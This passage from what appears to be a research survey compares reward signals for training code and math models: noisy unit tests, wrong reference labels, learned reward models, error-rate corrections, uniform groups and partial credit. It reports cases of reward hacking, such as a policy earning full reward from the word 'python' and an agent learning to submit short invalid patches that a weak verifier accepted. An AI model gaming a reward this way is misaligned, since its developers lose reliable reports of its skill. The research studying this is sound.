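Errors in real test suites behave differently from these artificial triggers. In Zhang's experiment with the original MBPP tests, training on them reduced performance on held-out problems by at most 0.75 points, at 95% confidence. The loss was this limited even though, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the extended tests.

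The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow when Zhang doubled the training length. In the largest single source of errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not settled on a trick. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training with the weak tests failed to correct existing mistakes but didn't add new ones.

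The errors were also concentrated in the 77 training problems that Zhang had identified as leaky before training. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on those problems, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A wrong program that passes one problem's three tests doesn't help in solving other problems.

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues found more harm from weak tests. They used TACO, a set of programming-contest problems, about 4,000 of which had five tests or fewer, and generated new suites with at least 16 tests per problem. Models with 7 billion parameters did 3% to 5% better across three coding benchmarks when trained on the new suites. TACO's problems are harder than MBPP's and the models were larger than Zhang's, either of which could explain why weak tests did more harm here. The new tests also rejected programs that were correct but too slow, so part of the gain may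 come from a stricter standard.

In mathematics, the reference answer may be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on only wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean labels, and no better than rewarding the policy merely for putting its answer in a box. An earlier study had reported that entirely wrong answers worked almost as well as right ones, but 16.4% of its "wrong" labels, which came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were correct, because some problems had several valid answers and the original checker had missed equivalent forms. Zhu and Kang removed these labels and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

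The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong. These labels are harmful because they match mistakes the policy is already likely to make. During training, the policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the clean ones.

Zhu and Kang also checked 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Training on the corrected versions gave 5.7% to 12.1% higher accuracy across five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. Human annotators made these errors, so labels built from a model's mistakes aren't the only ones that can harm training.

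So one paper can find an imperfect verifier good enough and another can find noisy data destructive without contradicting each other. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of noise. It matters most whether one habit earns undeserved passes on many problems. Plesner and colleagues redraw their random flips each time, so no habit can exploit them. Zhang's leaky tests reward particular programs on particular problems. Zhu and Kang's labels reward mistakes the policy already favours. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the word "python" earned a full reward on every problem.

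These results weaken the case for smoothing. A reward model can average out random flips and the gaps in individual test suites, but those errors did the least harm in these experiments. It can't average out an error that gives unearned reward on every problem. The gains that Ye and colleagues report are the best evidence here that repairing thin suites is worth the effort, and they came from adding tests rather than from smoothing.

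A learned verifier's errors can harm training. When Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a 4-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even though the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, validation reward reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one training run.

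### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the training signal without a reward model. If a wrong output passes with probability FPR and a correct one with probability TPR, the corrected reward

r̂ = (r − FPR)/J

averages 0 for wrong outputs and 1 for correct ones. With the 17% test suite, a pass earns 1 and a fail earns −0.20. A wrong program then averages 0.17 × 1 − 0.83 × 0.20, which is zero apart from rounding. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. It requires both error rates and becomes erratic when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies everything. They also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small language model.

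The backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it subtracts one constant from every reward in the group and divides by another, and normalisation removes both. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalisation, according to Gupta and Joshi. But if the error rates are the same for all problems, the backward correction then only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

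The reported gains are modest with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points for Cai and colleagues' method over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, using existing reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labelled data. In one of their tests with artificial noise, the corrected run of Llama-3.2-1B beat the run without noise, so the correction must have done more than remove noise, possibly by raising the effective learning rate. Their runs also omitted the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points in a short test, so a standard setup might show a smaller benefit from the correction.

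A correction based on average error rates gives every passing program the same reward. In the earlier group of eight, programs A, B and C all pass, so they get the same corrected reward, but a learned score might separate them. The correction also does nothing for a uniform group, such as one in which the checker rejects every correct answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* found uniform groups about 6.5 times as often as expected if outputs were independent and prompts equally difficult, though differences in difficulty between prompts could also explain this.

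Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction where its assumptions fail. With half of the mathematics labels wrong, they gave it the true noise rates, which developers would not normally know. It still gave no consistent gain over plain GRPO, and it and the four other improved algorithms they tried all stayed at least 3 points below training on clean labels. On the database queries, it ended 5.1% to 16.3% below training on corrected data, and for one large model it did worse than no correction. An average rate does not show which labels are wrong, and these errors followed the policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

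Repairing the verifier at its weak points looks more promising. Xu and colleagues send an answer to a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects it. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per training step. For code, Zhang audits the test suites before training, which takes only 16 sample programs per problem. The audit's leakiness score has a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that appear during training. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of those false positives.

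## Learned scores against unit tests in code training

DeepSeek published few details of its 2024 comparison between a learned score and raw test results. Two later projects ran the same kind of experiment on open models and reported much more. Each trained one copy of a policy on test verdicts and another copy on scores from a reward model fitted to test results. In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the tests did better in two of three comparisons. *CodeScaler* reports that the learned score did better in all six of its comparisons.

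### How the two teams built their reward models

Zeng and colleagues thought that existing code datasets had too few reliable tests, so they generated their own. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite questions from three Python collections as contest-style problems and propose about 20 tests for each, without running any code. Many of these tests were wrong, so they had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per problem and deleted every test that the program failed. They then dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 problems with about 16 tests each.

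The filter removes many wrong tests, but it also removes correct ones wherever the stronger model made a mistake. If the model's program crashes on empty lists, the filter removes every test for empty lists. One model filtered every suite, so many suites probably share the same gaps, which a learned score can't average out.

To train the reward model, the team sampled 16 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and paired them by pass rate. The better program in each pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests, so it could still fail three tests out of 16. The worse one had to pass at least one test, because many programs that passed none had failed over a missing package or a small syntax error. The two pass rates also had to differ by more than 40 percentage points. The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the roughly 300,000 resulting pairs with the Bradley-Terry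 loss.

*CodeScaler* used stricter labels, counting a solution as good only if it passed every test. Its problems came from DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems, each with at least five tests that the official solution passes. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the raw test verdicts for 250 steps and built 52,574 pairs from the solutions the policy wrote after the first 100 steps. It also added pairs in which the losing program solved a different problem, so that a policy couldn't earn reward with good code that ignored the question. The reward model started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model that already did well on standard benchmarks.

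During reinforcement learning, the team added two safeguards. A response had to contain exactly one block of code, and the code had to parse. A response that failed either check earned 0, and any other earned

R = ln(1 + eᶻ)

where z is the raw score. This is always positive, so code that parses always earns more than code that doesn't. For typical scores the formula changes very little. The average correct solution had a raw score of 10.94 and the average incorrect one 3.77, which become rewards of 10.94 and 3.79. A wrong program that parses therefore earns about a third as much as a correct one, while test verdicts give it the same zero as gibberish.

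### Results of the nine comparisons

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over several benchmarks. The two projects used different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. KodCode and rStarCoder are large sets of machine-generated problems with machine-generated tests.

| Policy | Training problems | Before training | Test verdicts | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
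| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AceCoder | 49.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | AceCoder | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | AceCoder | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepCoder | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DeepCoder | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | KodCode | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | KodCode | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | rStarCoder | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 |
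| Qwen3-14B-Base | rStarCoder | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

The learned score's one win in *AceCoder* comes entirely from MBPP and its extended version, where it led by 2.9 points. The tests were slightly ahead on the other seven measures. Differences of half a point probably mean little, since each result comes from a single short training run.

When training started from the base model, the two rewards produced almost the same improvement on HumanEval's short problems, from 61.6% to 83.5% with the score and 84.1% with the tests. On two harder benchmarks, BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many software libraries, and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the policy trained on the score ended below its starting point on four measures out of five. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "potential reward hacking", but they did not test the explanation. The reward model may also have scored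 the base model's programs unreliably. It was trained only on programs that an instruction-tuned model had written and that passed at least one test, and a base model early in training writes many worse programs.

*CodeScaler* used the AceCoder reward model on its own problems, and the model again scored lower than the unit tests, with 33.19% against 37.01% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 38.17% against 39.12% for the larger one. Skywork-Reward-V2, CodeScaler's starting model, scored lower still, with 29.33% and 35.08%.

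The differences grew when the team added 20,000 generated problems that had no tests. With Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward, training collapsed as responses grew extremely long and scores dropped. With the AceCoder model, performance declined throughout training. With CodeScaler, training stayed stable and reached 39.60%. The 14.64-point gain presented in the paper is relative to the untrained policy. The extra problems added about one point over training with CodeScaler on the original 24,000.

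CodeScaler's consistent lead over the tests extends to most individual benchmarks. Each of the six averages covers four benchmarks, and the learned score was ahead on 21 of the 24 results. Its largest average lead, 4.23 points for the larger policy on DeepCoder, may be partly due to a weak baseline. Training on the tests brought that policy to only 75.45% on MBPP, slightly below the smaller policy's 76.01%. Without MBPP, the average lead is still 3.6 points.

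### Labels, pass ratios and model size

Both projects found that the quality of the tests used to train a reward model matters. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on unfiltered tests reached 45.2% when choosing the best of 16 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, and one trained on filtered tests reached 47.7%.

*CodeScaler* also reports a more revealing experiment, which compares training results. It builds a second reward model in the same way, but from a policy's run on KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote both the tests and the solutions used to check them. It then uses each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base on rStarCoder. The main experiment's run on rStarCoder's own tests provides a third result for comparison.

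| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| score fitted to KodCode's tests | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| score fitted to DeepCoder's tests | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The score fitted to machine-generated tests did no better than machine-generated tests. The learned score pulled ahead only when it had learned from contest problems with better tests. So on the synthetic sets, much of CodeScaler's advantage seems to be knowledge carried over from good tests to problems with poor ones. That is a useful thing for a reward model to do, but a developer who has only poor tests can't count on it. (The comparison isn't perfect, because KodCode's checks are weaker than rStarCoder's.)

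The paper describes an rStarCoder problem that allows inputs up to 30 but whose tests stop at 9, so a program that would take far too long on larger inputs passes. The likely cause is that rStarCoder keeps only test cases on which most of 16 model-written solutions agree. The solutions disagree on hard inputs, so rStarCoder drops those inputs, much as AceCoder's filter would.

Looser labels had a less clear effect. The team trained a variant that counted a solution as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests. This lowered the average after training from 38.56% to 37.94%, which the team attributes to noisier labels. However, the drop comes almost entirely from MBPP, where the variant scored 71.09% against 75.90%. The variant scored higher on CodeContests (35.04% against 33.94%) and Codeforces (21.44% against 19.61%), where partly correct solutions are probably most common. The evidence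 for strict labels is therefore weaker than it looks from the averages.

The size of the reward model mattered more. Policies trained with reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 35.40%, 37.20% and 38.56%, while training with unit tests gave 37.01%. Only the largest reward model clearly beat the tests, and it was as large as the policy it trained.

### Why a less accurate signal might train a better policy

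Given one solution that passed the unit tests and one that failed, CodeScaler scores the passing one higher 87.9% of the time. The tests rank every such pair correctly by definition, because the labels come from them. Yet the policy trained on CodeScaler's scores ended up passing more tests than the one trained on test results.

A rough calculation shows how much the disagreement should cost. The team reports that the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions lie 1.71 standard deviations apart. If a share a of a large group is correct, the difference between the average advantages of correct and incorrect solutions is

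1.71 / √(1 + 1.71² · a(1 − a))

When half the group is correct, the gap between passing and failing solutions is 1.30 with the score and 2 with the test verdict. When one solution in eight is correct, the gaps are 1.49 and 3.02. The score therefore pushes the policy towards passing solutions half to two thirds as strongly as the tests do. It may separate passing from failing solutions better within a single problem than across all of them. But the team measured the separation on the same problems, and on solutions by the same base model, that it had used to train CodeScaler, so the score may do worse on new problems.

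Errors in the tests can explain only part of the disagreement. Among groups with mixed verdicts, the team found 347 in which the highest-scored solution failed and 166 in which the lowest-scored one passed. Tests that check too little accept wrong programs, and those programs would be among the 166. The 347 highest-scored programs each failed at least one test that the official solution passes, so nearly all of them must be wrong. CodeScaler's biases explain these cases better. The wrong programs it ranked first were 28% longer than the correct ones it ranked first, and came with 38% more reasoning text.

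The team credits the denser signal, which matters most in uniform groups. These were probably common on hard problems at first, since Qwen3-8B-Base starts by solving only about 5% of Codeforces problems. The extra signal could easily outweigh a weaker push in the mixed groups, but the paper has no run that used the score in only one kind of group, so this is unconfirmed.

Some of the gain may not require a reward model. Early in training, around a third of the policy's responses contained no valid code, and the safeguards rewarded wrong but valid programs over invalid ones. Adding both safeguards to Skywork-Reward-V2 raised its average result from 29.3% to 32.0%. No run added a similar safeguard to the test-based reward, such as the separate reward that *CodeRL* used for programs that don't compile. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that a simple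 reward based on static checking, which analyses code without running it, beat the execution reward on three models out of four. Beating a test-based reward is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise correct programs.

The comparison also differed in compute. CodeScaler's training pairs came from a full 250-step run on test verdicts, so the policy trained on its score depended on two reinforcement-learning runs, while the baseline had one. A fairer baseline would have trained on the tests for longer, but the team extended a run to 650 steps only with the learned score. CodeScaler had also trained on many solutions to the DeepCoder problems before it scored new ones. It also won on KodCode and rStarCoder, so familiarity with particular problems isn't the whole explanation, though on those sets it had the advantage of better tests. Its earlier training as a general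 reward model can't explain the wins by itself either, since Skywork-Reward-V2 lost badly even with the safeguards.

Chance remains a possible explanation, because the paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars, and averaging eight solutions per problem reduces only the noise in the evaluation. If each comparison were a coin toss, six wins out of six would happen one time in 64. So the direction of the difference is probably real, but a lead of one or two points could easily be twice as large or close to zero in another run.

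### Software-engineering agents

Getting a pass/fail verdict takes the most resources for software-engineering agents, which work inside a real repository, often for dozens of steps, and then submit a patch. Checking the patch requires a container with all the project's dependencies. The tests are also less reliable than those in programming contests, because developers wrote many of them for one particular fix.

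Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a reward model for this setting at Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It takes the full record of an attempt, including the patch, and predicts whether the attempt resolved the issue. The score S is the probability it assigns to "yes". It was trained on about 100,000 attempts labeled by tests. Long inputs were essential because only 12.5% of attempts fit in full within a 32,000-token limit, while 99.5% fit within 128,000.

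For reinforcement learning, the team combined the score with the verdict:

- an attempt that passes the tests earns 1 + S
- a finished attempt that fails earns S
- an unfinished attempt earns S − 0.5

For finished attempts, this is the Qwen2.5-Math reward plus a constant, which cancels. Training also divides by the group's standard deviation, so when every attempt in a group fails, the learned score and the penalty for unfinished attempts determine the whole update.

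On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the combined reward reached 54.8% and the tests alone 51.8%. The learned score alone improved faster at first but levelled off at a weaker result. The team also tested the trained policies on other benchmarks, the last of which covers command-line tasks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
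| tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| a weaker score alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training on the learned score instead of the tests made almost no difference here, but using both helped on every benchmark. The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks, each attempted once, and sampling error alone is about two points per result. The consistency across benchmarks is more convincing than any single figure, but all the columns report results for the same few policies. The combined reward also penalised unfinished attempts, which the test-only reward apparently did not, so the learned score may not account for all of the improvement.

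Later work obtained similar gains without a separate reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had the current policy compare pairs of its own failed attempts, using the reference patch as a guide. The method turned these comparisons into a reward between −0.15 and 0.15, so that no failure could outrank a pass, and ignored small differences. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3-14B from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 steps and Qwen3-32B from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270. Random rewards of the same size didn't produce the gains, so the rankings must have contained useful information. Some of it may have come from the reference patch, which is not an input to SWE-RM.

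Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, dropped the tests from the training loop. They stopped each attempt after a fixed number of turns and had a language model score the unfinished work against task-specific criteria. A stronger model had derived these criteria by comparing earlier attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed, so test results still shaped the reward. Averaged over three splits of SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.5 9B reached 51.6% with this method, compared with 49.7% when trained on complete attempts and test results. The method also used 52.7% fewer tokens. Results on individual splits vary by one to three points, so the reduction in tokens is better established than the improvement in score.

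This result makes CodeScaler's disagreement with the tests less surprising. The scores that Yao and colleagues used agreed with the final verdicts on only 60% to 65% of pairs, yet the policy still did at least as well. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two attempts that look equally good halfway through can end differently. The policy may also learn something from a score for sound debugging habits that it wouldn't learn from a verdict on one patch. To avoid magnifying noise, Yao and colleagues also discarded groups in which the judge's scores differed little, and they didn't divide by the standard deviation.

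A learned model can also imitate the test run. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that reads the patch, the hidden tests and the reference fix, writes a predicted test report and then gives a pass or fail. The policy still receives one bit, so this doesn't smooth the signal, but it removes the need for containers to run the tests. Training on these predicted verdicts raised a 32-billion-parameter policy from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The predictions matched the real tests 75% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that the model accepted about a quarter of the patches that really failed, for a Youden's J of about 0.5. A version that gave its verdict without reasoning first was less accurate, and after about 20 training steps the policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that this version accepted. *SWE-World* reports no matching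 run on real tests, so the effect of the errors on training is unknown.

Developers still mostly train these agents on test results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes rewards from compilation and unit tests, and *CodeMidas* (2026) uses synthesised tests with no reward model. Even the Qwen Team (2026), writing six months after SWE-RM, keeps test suites as the basic reward for such tasks in *The Verification Horizon*. It focuses on screening out bad tasks and monitoring for cheating.

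### Why good selectors can make bad rewards

Researchers judge most reward models for code by how well they pick the best of several finished solutions. This test takes little compute, but it is a poor guide to how well a model works as a training reward. The smallest version of CodeScaler picked worse solutions than Skywork-Reward-V2 (38.16% against 41.17%), yet the policy trained on it did better (35.40% against 29.33%). With AceCoder's reward model, choosing the best of 64 programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.2% to 57.8%, while training on the same score raised it only to 55.3%.

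Shum and colleagues found that two early reward models improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. Selection depends only on which solution ranks first, while training uses the score of every solution in the group, including the many bad ones. The reward model from the collapsed run was much worse at ranking passing attempts above failing ones overall, with an AUC 0.095 lower.

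Its scores were also about three times further from the true success rates, and Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs good calibration as well as good ranking. The case for calibration is weaker than the case for ranking. A reward model that halved every probability would be badly calibrated, but dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the factor, just as it cancels HERO's prompt weight. Only distortions that change the relative gaps between scores can affect training on the score alone.

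The two reward models were also trained on different data. The successful one was trained on attempts by several policies from a mixture of sources. The other was trained only on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 from a single source, with four failures for every success, and was then used to score a Qwen policy whose attempts may have looked quite different. AceCoder's reward model had the same kind of mismatch when it scored a base model, which was the only comparison it lost by a wide margin.

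## Whether the gain comes from better judgment or from finer grading

A learned score could train a better policy than the pass/fail verdict for two reasons. The reward model may detect errors that the tests miss, and so give a lower score to a program that passes by luck, such as program C. Or the score may help only because it separates outputs that share a verdict, which gives the policy something to learn from in uniform groups. Other methods may achieve either effect with fewer resources: more tests can improve the verdict, and resampling or partial credit can deal with uniform groups.

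### How common uniform groups are

A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty learns nothing from about 66% of groups of eight, by the earlier formula pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. In nearly all of those groups, every output fails. Larger groups help, but much less on the hardest problems.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
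| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% | about 0 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | about 0 | about 0 |

Uniform groups are more common than a policy's average pass rate suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. If a policy always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 50% but every group is uniform. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that estimating the share of uniform groups from the average pass rate can only underestimate it. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, in groups of four. In one logged run, the average pass rate of 25% predicted that 32% of groups would be uniform, but 69% of the 800 groups were. Every output failed in 55% of the groups and every output passed in 14.5%.

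Nie and colleagues also calculate that 90% of groups of two are uniform, which is probably too high. They measured a pass rate of 0 on 57.5% of problems and 1 on 22.5%. The formula then gives 90% only if the measured pass rate on the other problems was about one half, as it would be with two samples per problem. In that case, 80% of the groups they observed were uniform.

Uniform groups can become more common during training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.8% of groups of eight were uniform in a run on competition mathematics, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. This is probably because more problems become fully solved, a trend that *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also reports. A learned score helps less in groups where every output passes, since most of those outputs are already right.

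### Discarding uniform groups, or learning from them

If 66% of groups are uniform, DAPO has to sample about three times as many groups as it uses, because it replaces the uniform ones. Adding this resampling raised Qwen2.5-32B from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, the largest gain from any of the five changes in *DAPO*. The resampling was added after the other four changes, so it might have helped less by itself. Resampling also reduced the time needed to reach a given accuracy, because training took fewer steps.

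*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that resampling with groups of eight used more compute without improving accuracy. The paper suggests that resampling may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the inferior ones. But DAPO discards whole groups, so this experiment may have tested a different method.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that resampling with a fixed group size almost guarantees that hard prompts drop out, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the number of samples to the prompt. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 samples at a pass rate of 5%, but about 3,000 at 0.1%. At the lower rate, using a score that can rank failures may take less compute than sampling until one attempt succeeds.

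Nie and colleagues keep the uniform groups and replace the group average with a fixed reference point. Each output gets the advantage

A = 2r − 1

which is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, whatever the rest of the group did. When every output fails, the policy moves away from all of them. This helps because the average direction that makes wrong outputs more probable is ∇log(1 − p) = −∇p/(1 − p), so the opposite direction raises p. All-fail groups occur with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, and their average contribution is

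(1 − p)ᴳ · ∇p/(1 − p) = (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ ∇p

If the policy almost never succeeds, ∇p is close to zero, so the contribution is tiny. The weakest model tested, Qwen3.5-2B, didn't improve.

With groups of four, the fixed reference raised Qwen3.5-9B from 25.5% to 73.8% on GSM8K, while the usual group average raised it to only 28.4%. With groups of eight, the two methods reached 85.8% and 81.7%, so doubling the group size removed most of the difference.

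The 45-point gap overstates how much the policy learned about mathematics. The untrained model scored 25.5% when it always chose the most probable token, but 81.4% when Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens on 200 of the questions. Much of the training gain may therefore come from learning to give the answer in the expected form. On sampled answers, the fixed reference led by about 8 points. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, it scored slightly lower than the group average, 29.3% against 32.3%. Its three runs there ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%.

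Even so, changing one line of the algorithm made a large difference in small groups without adding any information about the outputs. A learned score that beats plain GRPO in groups of four or eight may owe part of its lead to the weakness in plain GRPO that this change addressed.

### Partial credit for passing some tests

Rewarding the share of tests passed breaks many ties without a reward model. If finer grading alone were enough, this should produce much of the gain from a learned score.

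Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards under otherwise identical conditions in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three policies for 768 steps with groups of 16 outputs, and repeated one comparison with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other outputs in the group as the baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of 403 test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

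| Policy and algorithm | One attempt: verdict | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: verdict | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first comparison, partial credit sped up early progress, but the lead disappeared. By the end, the two policies either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems. Starting with partial credit and switching to the pass/fail verdict after 256 steps also made no difference, with a result of 40.6%.

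Mistral reports a similar result in *Magistral* (2025), its paper on its reasoning models. Training a 24-billion-parameter policy for 250 steps with partial credit discarded a third as much data as training with pass/fail rewards, but the policy scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

A program can pass most tests and still be a poor starting point for a correct solution. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two large ones that require an efficient algorithm. In a group of eight programs, seven use a slow method and pass only the easy tests, so each gets a reward of 0.9. The eighth uses the efficient algorithm but has a small bug, so it passes both large tests but only 12 easy ones and gets 0.7. GRPO then gives each slow program an advantage of +0.38 and the efficient one −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. With a pass/fail reward, all eight would fail and none would move the policy.

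Li and colleagues found real cases like this. In one problem, a program that relied on dividing very large integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time and received a higher reward than a program closer to a correct solution.

To see how common such cases were, they took 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test, and had DeepSeek-R1 compare each program with a correct solution. In 318 groups, some programs needed only small repairs and others had a fundamentally wrong approach. In 36.5% of these, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. So the share of tests passed is a weak guide to progress, though better than nothing. They also report that 57.4% of the 392 groups contained both a program with a wrong approach that gained probability and a repairable program that lost it. That figure is weaker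 evidence, because a group of 16 needs only one of each to count, and even a fairly good ranking would often produce such a pair.

A single trial update on each of the same groups gives more direct evidence. Updating on partial credit barely changed the probability of a correct reference program, while adding a correct program to the group raised it noticeably more. Partial credit gives the policy a signal when every program fails, but on average that signal doesn't point towards a correct solution.

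Better weights may fix some of this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that on 53% of the problems in TACO, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests most of the time. They argue that easy tests dominate the reward by sheer number. (A test that every program passes is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every reward and the group average removes it. The damage comes from easy tests that a few programs fail, as in the example above.) Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

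w = e^(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ)

where ρ is the share of the policy's programs that pass the test, N(ρ) counts the tests of similar difficulty, α sets how strongly hard tests count and δ is a small constant. In the example, these weights would put the efficient program first.

VeRPO also adds the pass/fail verdict on the whole test suite to its reward. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 points with it, while rewarding the plain share of tests passed sometimes did worse than rewarding the verdict alone. But when Li and colleagues used a simpler difficulty weighting, the policy reached 40.4%, against 40.6% with the verdict. Their weights were fixed before training, whereas VeRPO's change with the policy. CodeScaler's looser labels, which also counted partly correct programs as good, had no clear effect.

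*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses partial credit on a task where each program must come with a proof that it meets its specification. The reward is a weighted share of the conditions that the program provably meets. The condition on the final result counts fully, array bounds and similar safety conditions count half, and loop invariants and termination count a quarter. A large bonus for complete verification discourages the policy from settling for partial credit. Even the untrained policy's failed attempts meet many of these conditions, so they can receive different rewards.

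These experiments make it unlikely that a learned score helps merely by giving different numbers to different failures. The share of tests passed also does that, but it brought no lasting gain without careful weighting.

### Better tests

Writing more or harder tests makes verdicts more accurate but tends to create more uniform groups, in which every program gets the same verdict. Suppose a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, and the test suite passes 17% of wrong programs, whose bugs are unrelated. About 19% of programs pass, and 19% of groups of eight are uniform. A perfect suite passes only the correct 2%, and 85% of groups are uniform. If training still improves, the gain must come from better judgment, because the policy has fewer groups to learn from.

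*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B once with newly generated tests and once with existing public ones. The model kept improving for longer on medium and hard problems with the new tests. But the paper chose the 3,000 training problems separately for each kind of test and apparently also changed the sandbox that ran the programs, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked its generated tests against 1.72 million submissions with known outcomes, and also reports considerable advantages in reinforcement learning.

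The variety of the tests matters as well as their number. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the roughly 100 tests per problem in CodeContests+ as too similar and replaces them with about 200 that are more varied.

These results, along with the 3% to 5% gain that Ye and colleagues got from larger test suites, suggest that better judgment can help on hard problems. It seems to matter little on easy ones, since Zhang found a difference of 0.20 points on MBPP.

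### Why a less accurate reward can teach faster

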